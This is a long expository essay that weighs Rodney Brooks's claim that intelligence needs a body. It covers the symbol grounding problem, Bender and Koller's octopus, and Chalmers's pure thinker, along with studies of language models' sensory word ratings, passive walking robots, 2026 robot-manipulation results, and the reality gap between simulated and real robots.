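Brooks's maxim that "the world is its own best model" is good advice for learning the current state of the world. A robot that can look at a doorway should check whether it is clear rather than rely on a stored belief, and Shakey's team spent much effort keeping such beliefs up to date. In tasks like jigsaw puzzles, where the current scene determines the next move and mistakes are easy to undo, frequent sensing can replace a model almost entirely.

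The slogan fails when an agent needs to predict the results of actions it has not yet taken. The robot at the door has to choose between horn and lamp before it presses the button, and nothing it can see then will help it choose. It could ask for a few practice presses, which would be in Brooks's spirit, but to benefit from them it would have to record how often the door opened, and that record is a partial model. Kirsh had identified the same limit in his tea tray example. The theorem makes this limit precise, at least for agents that must handle many long goals in a fairly simple kind of world.

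Animals seem to have passed this limit long ago. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts Edward Tolman's finding, published in 1948, that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked. According to the same survey, it is contested whether language models have world models. Part of the difficulty is that the term is so broad. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), it now covers everything from video generators to policies that contain a model only implicitly. Brooks's better robots had world models in this implicit sense. He was right that they did not need the kind Shakey had, with a symbol for every box and a planner that used those symbols, and none of the results since 1991 shows that a more general agent would need that kind either.

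## Does meaning require physical contact with the world?

Brooks argued that a program's symbols get their meaning only from other symbols unless the program senses and acts in the physical world. A pressing question about large language models is whether their symbols could get meaning from anything else. These models learn by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, and they can discuss lemons at length without ever having sensed one.

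### Harnad's dictionary

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his best-known example, in which a learner who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more strings of characters to look up, a cycle Harnad called a merry-go-round, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. A Chinese speaker could find meaning in the learner's notes, but that meaning would come from the speaker. Harnad wanted to know how symbols could have intrinsic meaning, which does not depend on an outside interpreter.

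Harnad's solution was to tie some of the symbols to the senses. The system would store iconic representations, which preserve the shape an object projects onto the sensors, and categorical ones, which keep only the features that distinguish one kind of object from another. A system that could pick out horses and stripes by sight could then learn "zebra" from the words "a horse with stripes". Only part of its vocabulary would need direct contact with the world. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad calls learning through the senses direct grounding and learning through words indirect grounding.

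Coelho Mollo and Millière object that a stored picture of a dog is just another internal representation. Linking the word "dog" to the picture doesn't explain what makes the picture about dogs. Resemblance alone can't explain it, since a photograph of one twin resembles the other equally well. The same objection applies to using a camera to solve the problem, because a camera only supplies more numbers.

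Some roboticists reject the question. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015), a survey, calls the symbol grounding problem ill-posed because it assumes the picture of the mind it was meant to criticise, in which a machine starts with ready-made symbols that somebody must then attach to things. Luc Steels, who devised the rock-collecting problem, had already declared in a paper's title that the grounding problem "has been solved". This attitude makes sense for someone building a robot that develops its own categories from what it senses, but it is less helpful for a language model, which gets its words from people.

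### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system that has seen only form, the text itself, cannot learn meaning, even in principle. They defined meaning as the relation between the text and what somebody intends to communicate with it.

They illustrated the argument with two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands, who send each other messages over an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself. It can produce a suitable reply to a remark about coconuts, but it has never been able to connect the signal for "coconut" with actual coconuts.

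Bender and Koller expected the islanders to notice eventually that an octopus was replying. If one of them asked how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus would have no sensible reply, because it had never perceived the objects involved. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so this part of the argument is less convincing now. That leaves the intuition that the octopus's messages would mean nothing even if nobody ever noticed the switch. No conversation could test this intuition, since the conversation would go perfectly whether or not the messages meant anything.

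The argument depends on form and meaning being separable, so that a system could master form completely and learn nothing about meaning. The best objection is that text reflects the world it describes. People tend to report events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", and to put words for related things close together. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024) cites work by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues suggesting that a model trained on text about colours arranges them internally in nearly the same pattern as one also trained on images. The octopus could therefore learn a good deal about how coconuts relate to trees, food and falling.

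But a pattern of relations does not determine which things are related. Four items in a fixed order could be the floors of a building or the runners in a race. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this, and conclude that matching structure can contribute to reference but cannot establish it alone. The objection shows that the octopus could learn much more than Bender and Koller allowed, but not that its signals refer to anything.

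*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* reaches the same conclusion as Bender and Koller, but argues from speakers' intentions. Many expressions have several possible meanings, and the speaker's intention determines which one applies. If language models have no intentions, their outputs have no meaning. Even if this is correct, it doesn't support Brooks's argument for a body, because a robot without intentions would still produce meaningless outputs, and a mind with intentions would meet the requirement without a body.

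### What connects a word to a thing

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that the debate has confused five kinds of grounding:

| Kind | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | "Dog" and actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A word and sensory or motor representations | "Dog" and a mental image of a dog |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Dog", "pet" and "furry" |
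| Communicative | Two speakers' uses of a word | Two people check that they mean the same by "dog" |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | "Dog" and a database entry about dogs |

They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, because the other four kinds of grounding connect representations to more representations. MYCIN's store of medical rules, for example, gave it epistemic grounding, but the rules were symbols too. They allow a possible exception for words such as "and", whose meanings seem to consist entirely of the inferences they permit. If they are right about "and", Brooks's chain does not always have to end outside the symbols, but the exception does not cover words such as "lemon".

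To explain referential grounding, they borrow two conditions from philosophical theories of representation:

1. The internal state carries information about the thing through some chain of causes, as smoke carries information about fire.
2. The state has the function of carrying that information, because evolution, learning or training preserved it for doing so.

The first condition is not enough because such information is everywhere and is never wrong. When a lamp heats a thermostat, its thermometer gives accurate information about the air next to the lamp. The reading counts as an error only because the thermometer's function is to track the room's temperature.

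Language models can meet the first condition indirectly, through the people who wrote their training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with how most people know about enriched uranium, which they have never been near but have heard or read about from others. Their word "uranium" still refers to it.

The second condition is harder to meet, because predicting the next word looks like a purely linguistic function. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on a later stage of training, in which people compare pairs of answers and training makes the preferred answers more probable. Suppose people who are asked to choose the more accurate answer prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. Training strengthens whatever internal states led to "Canberra", and it does so because of a fact about Australia. If the model later answers "Sydney", it has misrepresented the world as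 well as departed from a pattern in text.

They argue more tentatively that next-word prediction may sometimes be enough. Models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop internal states that track the position on the board, and those states affect which moves the models predict.

On this account, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A language model that sends commands to a separate robot controller does not refer to anything new just because the robot moves. In a 2026 blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière call newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics more interesting, because their training combines images, the robot's bodily states and its movements. Some of such a system's internal states survive training because they help it bring about a particular result in the world. Brooks would recognise this as one of several routes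 to meaning.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the only relevant kind but considers the problem unsolved. The most serious objection comes from *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, which accepts both conditions but denies that language models meet the second. It argues that fine-tuning directs a model's representations towards human beliefs. If most of the judges thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, the same procedure would reinforce the answer "Sydney".

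This is a good objection to training by opinion, but some training tests success differently. A training program can run code that a model has written and check the output, which depends on what the computer does, whatever anyone believes. In a simpler case, Etzioni's softbot ran `ls`, and the files on the disk determined the names that came back. Its programmers had included the command for that purpose. By the two conditions, the softbot's symbol for `paper.tex` referred to a file without the help of a body. A software environment can therefore end Brooks's chain for symbols about software. For symbols about lemons, a system needs either its own sensors or information from people who have perceived lemons.

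The two conditions may also be too easy to meet. In a comment on the blog post, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also select the internal states of a PID controller, a simple feedback device, because they guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such a controller has states that refer, since they explicitly don't claim that language models understand anything. But *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what reference achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Brooks's argument required internal states to mean something to the system itself, and a controller whose states refer to an oven's temperature seems to fall well short of that.

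### Chalmers's pure thinker

Chalmers rejects the claim that a being can think only if it can sense or once could. He counts awareness of one's own body as a sense, and says his arguments work equally well against the claim that thinking requires movement.

Chalmers's counterexample is a "pure thinker", a being that has never had senses or even mental images. It might start by judging that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Avicenna described a similar case in the eleventh century, in which a man created floating in the air, seeing and touching nothing, would still affirm that he existed. Chalmers notes that the floating man is not quite a pure thinker, because he has senses he isn't using.

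Chalmers argues that a pure thinker is conceivable, and that whatever is conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. He then looks for such a reason in theories that tie thought to the senses, the environment, the body or action. Each theory has a weak form, which applies to some thoughts, and a strong form, which applies to all of them. For instance, the concept *red* plausibly has a visual element, but it is much harder to find one in the concept *two*. Chalmers concludes that the evidence supports only the weak forms, which leave room for a pure thinker.

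The obvious objection is that a pure thinker could be conceivable without being possible. Before anyone knew the composition of water, people could conceive of water without hydrogen. Thinking might likewise have a hidden nature that involves sensing, in which case the supposed pure thinker would be doing something else, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He replies that schminking would matter just as much as thinking, but admits that his arguments are far from conclusive.

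Another difficulty is that saying the being judges that one plus one is two assumes its internal states are already about numbers. Harnad used his dictionary example to question that kind of assumption. Chalmers has a reasonable answer for logic and arithmetic, where a concept's role in reasoning may be enough to fix its meaning. He agrees that a pure thinker would be badly limited in most other subjects. It could not fully grasp *loud* or *walking*, and it could think of water only under some abstract description.

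Adding language removes many of these limits. A being that exchanged text with people could pick up the name "Obama" and think about the man, because the chain of people using the name leads back to him. It would still lack a full understanding of *red*. Chalmers compares it to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. He claims that a lack of senses would not prevent language models from thinking, but not that they do think.

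Chalmers also predicts that adding images will not improve a powerful model's answers to text questions if its training text already contains the same information. The versions of GPT-4 trained with and without images scored similarly on standard exams, which fits this prediction. But exams mostly test what people write down, and people may write much less about how it feels to hold or kick something.

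### Comparing models' ratings with people's

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this information language models pick up. They asked four models to rate about 4,442 English words and compared their ratings with two existing sets of human ratings, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were also trained on images.

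The ratings covered 18 dimensions. Six asked how strongly people experience what a word refers to through a particular sense, including awareness of the inside of the body. Five asked how much they experience it through actions of a particular body part, such as the hands or the torso. The other seven, such as how pleasant or how abstract a word's meaning is, did not ask directly about the senses or movement. The models at first generated replies that they had no body, so the researchers changed "do you experience" to "do human beings experience".

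People don't fully agree with one another on such questions, so Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Type of dimension | GPT-3.5 | PaLM | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor (7) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
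| Sensory (6) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Motor (5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

GPT-4 agreed with people least about the senses and movement, but still did surprisingly well for a system without a body. Its ratings for touch and for hand and arm actions agreed with individual people's ratings better than those people's ratings agreed with one another. This is probably partly a statistical effect, because a model's ratings resemble an average of many people's, and an average agrees with individuals better than they agree with each other. Compared with the average human ratings, GPT-4 scored 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm actions, where 1 would mean that it ranked the words in the same order.

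Xu and colleagues also compared how the ratings grouped words. Across all the sensory dimensions, for example, pasta should be closer to noodles than to roses, even though pasta and roses both have a strong smell. By this measure, the two OpenAI models were only slightly worse on the senses than on the non-sensorimotor dimensions, but much worse on movement. The two Google models were about equally poor on the senses and movement.

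To estimate the effect of images, the researchers compared each image-trained model with the text-only model from the same company. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly in dimensions closely linked to vision in people's ratings. The strength of this link explained about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement across dimensions, and about 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. The models' ratings for touch also came closer to people's, which suggests that pictures can supply some information about how things feel. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than image training, and neither company had disclosed enough about training to separate the causes.

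Xu and colleagues conclude that a considerable amount of sensory and motor input "appears essential" for human-like concepts, but their data support only a weaker claim. They suggest that the models may have done badly on movement because people seldom describe it in writing, in which case more detailed text could close the gap without a body.

The four models date from 2023, but Xu and colleagues report that a later one, DeepSeek-V3, performed much like GPT-4. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 newer models on a different task, repeating two experiments in which people list the properties that an abstract word brings to mind. The models' answers differed greatly and consistently from people's, although related studies had found that models can approximate people's ratings of emotional, sensory and motor experience. The study also found internal features related to the senses, inner states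 and social life in two of Google's Gemma 3 models. A model may therefore hold information about how people experience a concept without mentioning it when asked to list properties. The differences between the models' lists and people's also make it hard to argue that language models differ from people only on bodily concepts.

These experiments can show how much a model has learned about human experience, and whether pictures add to that knowledge, but not whether its words refer to anything. A spreadsheet of the human ratings would match them perfectly, yet nobody would say it knows what a rose is. Conversely, a person born without a sense of smell might rate the scent of roses quite wrongly and still be talking about roses.

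## Does intelligent behaviour require a body?

Testing what a machine can do is much easier than testing whether its words refer to anything. A single machine that behaves intelligently without a body would refute Brooks, but whether such a machine exists depends partly on what counts as a body.

### What counts as a body

Brooks meant a physical body, but Quick, Dautenhahn and colleagues (1999), in *On Bots and Bacteria*, proposed a definition that doesn't mention matter. A system is embodied in an environment if, for as long as both exist, some states of the environment can change the system and some states of the system can change the environment. Brooks gave an airline reservation system as an example of something without a body, but it has one by this definition. Customers' requests change its database, and its bookings change which seats other customers can buy.

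The model for this definition was the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims straight for a while and then tumbles into a new, random direction. Its receptors can't tell where food is coming from, but food makes it tumble less often, so on the whole it moves towards food. Quick and his co-authors were writing a program, Phenomorph, to move around the Web in a similar way. Keywords chosen by the user took the place of food, and the more of them a page contained, the more likely Phenomorph was to "run" rather than "tumble". It did both by following links. At the time of the paper, it could not yet home in on relevant pages.

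Phenomorph is an odd test case because it hardly changes the Web, though reading a page might add a line to a server's log. Etzioni's softbot, which could rename and delete files, fits the definition much better. Quick and colleagues could answer that embodiment comes in degrees. They suggest measuring it by the complexity of the interaction between system and environment, but they did not do so themselves.

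A more common complaint is that the definition covers too much. Ziemke (2003), in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, illustrates this with a granite outcrop in Antarctica. The wind wears away the rock and the rock deflects the wind, so the rock is embodied. Ziemke distinguishes six meanings of the word:

| Meaning | What it requires | Can software qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Structural coupling | The system and its environment can change each other | Yes |
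| Historical | Past interaction with an environment has shaped the system | Yes, if the program organised itself instead of following an explicit design |
| Physical | A physical body, which for Brooks must have sensors and actuators | No |
| Organism-like | A physical body with some of an animal's form or senses | No |
| Organismic | A living body, which builds and maintains itself | No, and neither can present-day robots |
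| Social | Postures, gestures and expressions that affect dealings with others | Ziemke leaves this open |

If embodiment means structural coupling, intelligent behaviour requires a body almost by definition, since a system that can't affect anything doesn't behave. This is close to what Wooldridge meant by "situated", so he would have no reason to object. If embodiment means having a living body, Brooks's robots were not embodied. Ziemke complains that equating life with cognition avoids the question of what makes human thinking special.

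Brooks and Wooldridge disagree only about the physical meaning, which needs some care to define. A server is a physical object that has weight and gives off heat, and in the 1990s its disk drive had a motor, but it lacks sensors and actuators for dealing with the physical world around it. Ziemke declined to make physical sensors and actuators a separate category because he found it hard to say how they differ from other channels of influence. The difference is usually obvious for robots and chatbots, though, so the physical meaning is clear enough to test.

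### Walking without a controller

A passive-dynamic walker is a pair of mechanical legs that walks down a gentle slope with no motor, sensor or computer. Inventors have made toys of this kind since at least 1888. Around 1990, the engineer Tad McGeer built one with knees, and its gait looked surprisingly human from the side.

The walker needs a small push to get going. Its weight tips forward over the standing leg, whose curved foot rolls along the ground. The other leg swings forward from the hip like a pendulum, and its knee bends, then straightens until it hits a stop. When the heel lands, the impact uses up some energy, and the legs swap roles. Each step takes the walker slightly downhill, which replaces the lost energy.

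On level ground the energy has to come from another source. *Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) describes three robots, built at Cornell, Delft and MIT, that add a little power to such a design. The Cornell robot has a small motor that loads a spring during each step. When one foot is about to land, the spring extends the other ankle and pushes the robot forward. The hip has no motor, and the control program is 68 lines long.

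To compare walkers of different sizes, engineers use the cost of transport:

`cost of transport = energy used / (weight × distance)`

The units cancel, so the result is a plain number. An unpowered walker uses energy equal to its weight times the height it loses, so its cost of transport is the slope. If it needs a drop of 6 centimetres per metre, its cost is 0.06. The Cornell robot weighs about 125 newtons, walks at 0.4 metres per second and draws 11 watts, so its cost is 11 / (125 × 0.4), or about 0.2. The table also gives a figure that counts only the mechanical work of the motors or muscles.

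| Walker | All energy used | Mechanical work only |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Cornell robot | 0.2 | 0.055 |
| Delft robot | 5.3 | 0.08 |
| MIT robot | 10.5 | at least 0.02 |
| Honda's Asimo | 3.2 | 1.6 |

Asimo was a leading humanoid robot of the time, and its computer controlled the angle of every joint at every moment. Asimo used 16 times as much energy as the Cornell robot to move the same weight the same distance. The Delft and MIT robots used even more than Asimo, but for reasons that had little to do with their legs. The Delft robot ran on compressed gas and lost most of the energy in reducing the pressure. The MIT robot weighed under 3 kilograms and carried a computer that was powerful for such a small robot.

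The mechanical figures are a better test of the leg design, and on those all three robots did far better than Asimo. Asimo's figure is rough, though. *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2004), an earlier draft, shows that it comes from the robot's battery capacity, weight and speed, plus a guess that half the energy reached the joints as useful work. Asimo could also turn, climb stairs and stand on one foot, which presumably accounts for some of its extra energy use. The Cornell robot could only walk forward, and at its best it succeeded in about 30 per cent of attempts.

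The MIT robot is the most relevant to intelligence because it learned to walk on flat ground. It could already walk down a ramp with its ankles locked, so the learning program only had to adapt a gait that the body produced. The program did this in as little as ten minutes, without a simulation or a model of the robot's mechanics, and kept adapting when the floor changed.

Pfeifer and Bongard (2007), in *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think*, use the term morphological computation for cases where a body's shape and materials do work that a controller would otherwise have to do. They give the example of insect walking, based on research by the biologist Holk Cruse. When one leg pushes backwards, the insect's body moves forward, which bends or stretches the joints of every other leg on the ground. Sensors in those joints detect the change, so each leg can respond to the others without a central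 coordinator in the brain.

Calling this "computation" stretches the word, because a swinging leg follows the laws of physics as a falling stone does, and nobody says that the stone computes its path. Still, the right body leaves a designer with much less to control. But that body suits only certain conditions, and a soft rug or a different slope stops the unpowered walker. Pfeifer and Bongard also describe robots that tidy Styrofoam cubes into heaps although their only program is a reflex for avoiding obstacles. They fail to do so if the cubes are too heavy or too large, or if no walls surround the area.

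All of this shows that a good body is easier to control. That benefit doesn't apply to a program that proves theorems, which has no legs to coordinate. Pfeifer and Bongard want to go much further and explain human thought in terms of the body, but the walkers are strong evidence only about walking. Brooks writes in his foreword to their book that their view is perhaps not so controversial when applied to walking, but is an affront to modern thinking when applied to thought.

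### What programs without bodies have done

In 1996 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought the odds were "overwhelming" against a neural network without a body generalising as people do. Ziemke quotes him as saying that nothing is more alien to human life than a network with no up or down, front or back, inside or outside.

A mathematical result from late 2026 shows how far programs have come without a body. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. The exponential time hypothesis holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal version of Anthropic's Claude refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 by finding the core of a faster algorithm with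 no human input. OpenAI's AI also refuted it, with a computer-checked proof.

The other result comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported in November 2026 that the best public models could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. In March 2025 the equivalent task length was about an hour. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and an agent doing them has to run programs, read the errors and change its approach over a long period. The agent is situated in a computer system, as Wooldridge uses the term, although it doesn't have what Brooks means by a body.

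Anyone would call either of these things intelligent if a person had done it. The claim that intelligent behaviour requires a physical body is therefore false, unless "intelligent" means able to do everything a person can, including tying a shoelace. Brooks could adopt that stricter meaning, since he hoped to explain all of human intelligence. But then a body would be necessary only because some of the tasks are physical, and Etzioni and Wooldridge never denied that physical tasks require a body.

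The same record only partly supports Brooks's argument that the abilities that took evolution longest are the hardest to build. Reasoning turned out to be easier to build than much of what animals do with their bodies. But Brooks also advised researchers to build perception and movement first, and researchers built systems that can reason without doing so.

Evolutionary age is also a poor guide to the order in which machines acquired other abilities. Vertebrates with eyes are hundreds of millions of years older than writing, so by Brooks's argument seeing should be much harder to build than mathematics. Yet deep learning has been the dominant way to label photographs since 2012, as Brooks himself recounts in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), and programs took more than another decade to settle famous open problems in mathematics. Labelling a photograph is only a small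 part of seeing, so this comparison isn't decisive. But the order fits at least as well with the explanation that machines first learned what people had already recorded in large quantities. There are billions of photographs and pages of text, but almost no recordings of what hands feel.

### Robot hands in 2026

The Popular Science article *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, December 2026) described folding a single towel as one of the trickiest tasks robots had yet taken on. Newman (2026) observes in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that nearly all visible progress in AI is in work that can be done inside a computer, and that there is no robot equivalent of ChatGPT for people to try. Most people see only demonstration videos, which are less informative than published success rates because a video might show the one success in a hundred attempts.

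Robots do fairly well on tasks they have been trained to do. *LM-X* (2026) tested a new control model with four real robots on seven tasks, including precise insertion and arranging tableware. The model succeeded in 73.5 per cent of trials, and two rival models in 50.7 and 36.4 per cent. All three had trained on demonstrations of the same tasks, yet even the best failed in more than a quarter of trials.

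Unfamiliar tasks are much harder. In *Zero-WAM* (2026), a simulated robot followed videos of people to attempt seven tasks that were not in its robot training. It succeeded 47 per cent of the time, against 17 and 11 per cent for two other systems. Stacking three blocks was the hardest of the longer tasks, and the other two systems never managed it. According to Brooks, Heinrich Ernst had a computer-controlled arm stacking blocks at MIT by 1961, but Ernst built his system for that job, while the 2026 systems were attempting a task they had not trained on.

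*MotorMind* (2026) explains that the range of a robot model's training data limits its performance, and that a new setting or robot commonly requires fresh demonstrations. One response is to collect far more data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on over 100,000 hours of real robot movements. The model averaged 57.4 per cent on RoboCasa365, a large set of simulated household tasks, and beat the previous best by 10.8 percentage points. In another simulated test, with unfamiliar kinds of objects, it beat the strongest rival by 6 points. More data helps, but even this much has not produced a reliable household robot in simulation.

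*OpenRUA* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5, working as an ordinary coding agent with no robot training, access to a robot's software controls. The agent succeeded 99 per cent of the time on one simulated benchmark and 87 per cent on another. On unfamiliar RoboCasa365 tasks with several steps, it succeeded 28.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for RLDX-1, a model trained on robot data.

In simulation, the coding agent handled unfamiliar physical tasks better than a model that had learned from robots. This would be hard to explain if general knowledge had to come from controlling a body. However, contact and friction may be simpler in simulation than in a kitchen, and none of these tests measured how often a robot succeeds in a real home it has never seen.

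### Brooks on touch

In an essay on humanoid dexterity, published on his blog on 26 September 2025, Brooks argued that robots struggle to use their hands because they have almost no sense of touch, and nobody knows how to record touch data for them. Companies such as Tesla and Figure were planning to train humanoid robots on videos of people working with their hands. Brooks called the idea that these robots would match human workers within decades "pure fantasy thinking". He has a commercial interest in the question, because his own company builds wheeled warehouse robots and investors had asked him why it bothered building them.

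Brooks starts from three great successes of machine learning, in speech, images and text. It is tempting to think that engineers simply collected raw data and let the machine learn. He points out that in each case they first put the data into a form that suits human senses or language:

- Speech systems divide sound into short frames and frequency bands, using techniques that telephone engineers developed to keep compressed speech intelligible.
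- Image systems arrange pixels in a grid and look for the same patterns everywhere in it, a design inspired by studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys.
- Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and text is already a technology for storing language.

People have never had a way to record touch, send it elsewhere and play it back. Brooks concludes that video of moving hands leaves out the data that matters most.

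Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden to show how much touch matters. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are numbed with anaesthetic, and she fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

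The films show that a person who learned to use matches by touch struggles when touch suddenly disappears, but not that a machine which never had touch couldn't learn some other way. A reader made this objection under the essay and suggested other sensors, such as infrared or ultrasound. Brooks replied that he was arguing only against relying on ordinary cameras, which is a much narrower claim than the essay's title suggests. Another reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and holds down a job. Brooks answered that she works as a law clerk, and that her dexterity is at a very different level from what factory work or nursing requires. This is a fair reply about robots, but her job also shows how little a person's intelligence depends on skilful hands.

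The argument from past successes is weaker than the argument from matches. It rests on only three cases, and text fits the pattern badly, because a program chooses the tokens mostly by counting which strings of letters are common, a step that owes a lot to the invention of writing but little to hearing or sight.

Brooks also doubts that the companies are teaching the right kind of skill. Their systems mostly learn a direct link from what the sensors detect now to what the robot should do now. He thinks people often follow a plan and use touch to adjust it along the way. Although he once wanted to do without central planners, he now suggests that hands may need such a plan, perhaps in the form of a finite state machine, the device he built his robots from in 1986.

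Brooks expects the first profitable humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away, so it is too early to judge his forecast. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that February that investors were still putting billions of dollars into humanoids. The towel-folding robots don't count against Brooks. In his essay, he quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's earlier explanation of why towels are relatively easy. A robot can fold one by opening and closing a simple grip, it can see whether it has hold of the cloth, and an error of a centimetre or more does no harm. A robot that could light a match, or find keys at the bottom of a bag, with only cameras to guide it would be much better evidence against him.

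### Bodies at second hand

Brooks concedes in the same essay that language models learned to use language "with none of the long expected grounding" in experience of the real world, and says their success made his head spin. This is a large concession, because he wrote in 1991 that without such experience everything is random symbols.

A defender of embodiment can still reply that the experience is in the text. People with bodies wrote it, and they described what happens when a glass falls off a table and which way to turn a tap. On this view, a language model has no body of its own but benefits from what billions of people learned through theirs. Brooks explains that Turing listed three kinds of search that could lead to intelligence: intellectual, genetic and cultural. Learning from text might count as cultural search, in which intelligence develops through contact with others. Brooks had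 in mind robots that learn socially, but reading is also a way of learning from other people.

The reply is surely right about where these systems got their abilities. It also helps explain their weaknesses, since people write far more about mathematics than about how hard to grip a wet cup.

But this reply is inconsistent with the claim it was meant to defend. Under Brooks's hypothesis, an intelligent system must get all its knowledge through its own physical sensors. If second-hand knowledge is enough, the system itself doesn't need a body, as long as somebody had one at some point. An engineer could accept this and still try to build an intelligent program without a robot.

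Inheritance also cannot account for everything such a program does. No one had written down the faster algorithm for 3-SAT, or the hypothesis would already have been refuted. A defender could answer that the program inherited the concepts it used to find the algorithm, and that even abstract concepts originate in bodily experience, as Mark Johnson argued. Testing this would require a system that learned mathematics without any human writing. Chess and Go programs come a little closer, since the strongest rely more on search and learning than on human advice, but board games are a very narrow domain.

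The coding agent in *OpenRUA* showed that inherited knowledge can also be useful to a robot, but it still failed at more than 70 per cent of the unfamiliar multi-step tasks. More time to reason or more attempts to interact raised its success rate only up to a point. Some of the remaining failures are probably mistakes in planning or vision, which better models may fix without a new kind of data. If Brooks is right about touch, real kitchens will add failures of another kind, such as a cup slipping before the camera can detect the movement.

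## Can a simulation replace the real world? Brooks's objections and Jakobi's answer

Many of the household robot scores from 2026 come from simulated kitchens. These scores are useful only if the same controller also works on a real robot, and often it doesn't. Roboticists call this loss of performance the reality gap. Brooks expected most programs developed in simulation to fail on real robots because of it. Nick Jakobi, then a doctoral student at the University of Sussex, gave a good answer in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997). He ran a robot through a real maze 60 times without a failure, using a controller that had evolved in a simulation with no maze in it.

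### How a simplification spreads

By 1987, in *Intelligence without Representation*, Brooks had a rule that researchers should test a robot in the ordinary world from the start. He thought it disastrous to begin in a simplified world, even for a team that intended to move to the ordinary world later. His example was a room with matt walls, square corners and coloured blocks as the only obstacles, much like Shakey's laboratory. The rule therefore applies to physical test rooms as well as software.

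The problem starts when someone builds a module that happens to rely on a simplification. Colleagues then design other modules around its output, and those modules come to rely on the simplification too.

Suppose the walls are matt and evenly lit, so the vision module always finds an unbroken line where the wall meets the floor. The person writing the mapping module assumes unbroken lines and stores each room as a closed outline. The person writing the planner assumes closed outlines and treats everything inside one as floor. Nobody records that the robot depends on matt walls. When the team moves it to an office with a glossy wall, reflections leave gaps in the line. The team then has to change the mapping module to accept fragments and the planner to handle rooms with incomplete outlines.

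Brooks thought a team in this position would have to rebuild every part of the system, and perhaps rethink the whole design. He didn't mind starting with a simple robot, as he had with Allen, as long as it worked in a real room.

Brooks's argument depends on developers not knowing what their modules rely on. A team with a full list of each module's assumptions about paint and lighting could remove them one at a time. Brooks doubted that anyone would have such a list, and he seems right about large systems written by several people.

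### Problems that exist only in software

Brooks discussed simulation at more length in *Artificial Life and Real Robots*, a 1992 paper about evolving controllers. A program generates many random controllers, scores each one on a task and breeds the next generation from the better ones, with small random changes. This method needs so many tests that Brooks expected much of the work to take place in simulation. But he also called it "a near certainty" that programs which worked well on simulated robots would completely fail on real ones (quoted in Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, *Noise and The Reality Gap*, 1995).

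He also worried that researchers would solve problems that physical robots don't have, and gave perfect deadlock between two robots as an example. On a grid like Tileworld's, two simulated robots can meet head-on and block each other for ever by repeatedly choosing the same sidestep at the same instant. A researcher might spend a month on rules for who goes first. Two real robots always differ slightly in their wheels, batteries and sensor readings, so one of them will almost always move first.

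Brooks's other complaints concern things that a simulation gives the robot for free:

- Sensors that report objects. A simulated sensor may return "food, two squares north", but a real sonar returns only a distance. Brooks wrote that real sensors deliver "a fuzzy approximation" at best, and often something completely different from what they are supposed to measure.
- A global view. The program holds the position of everything in the simulated world, and one line of code is enough to give the robot information that no sensor of its own could supply. Its programmer can easily confuse what the robot knows with what the simulation knows.
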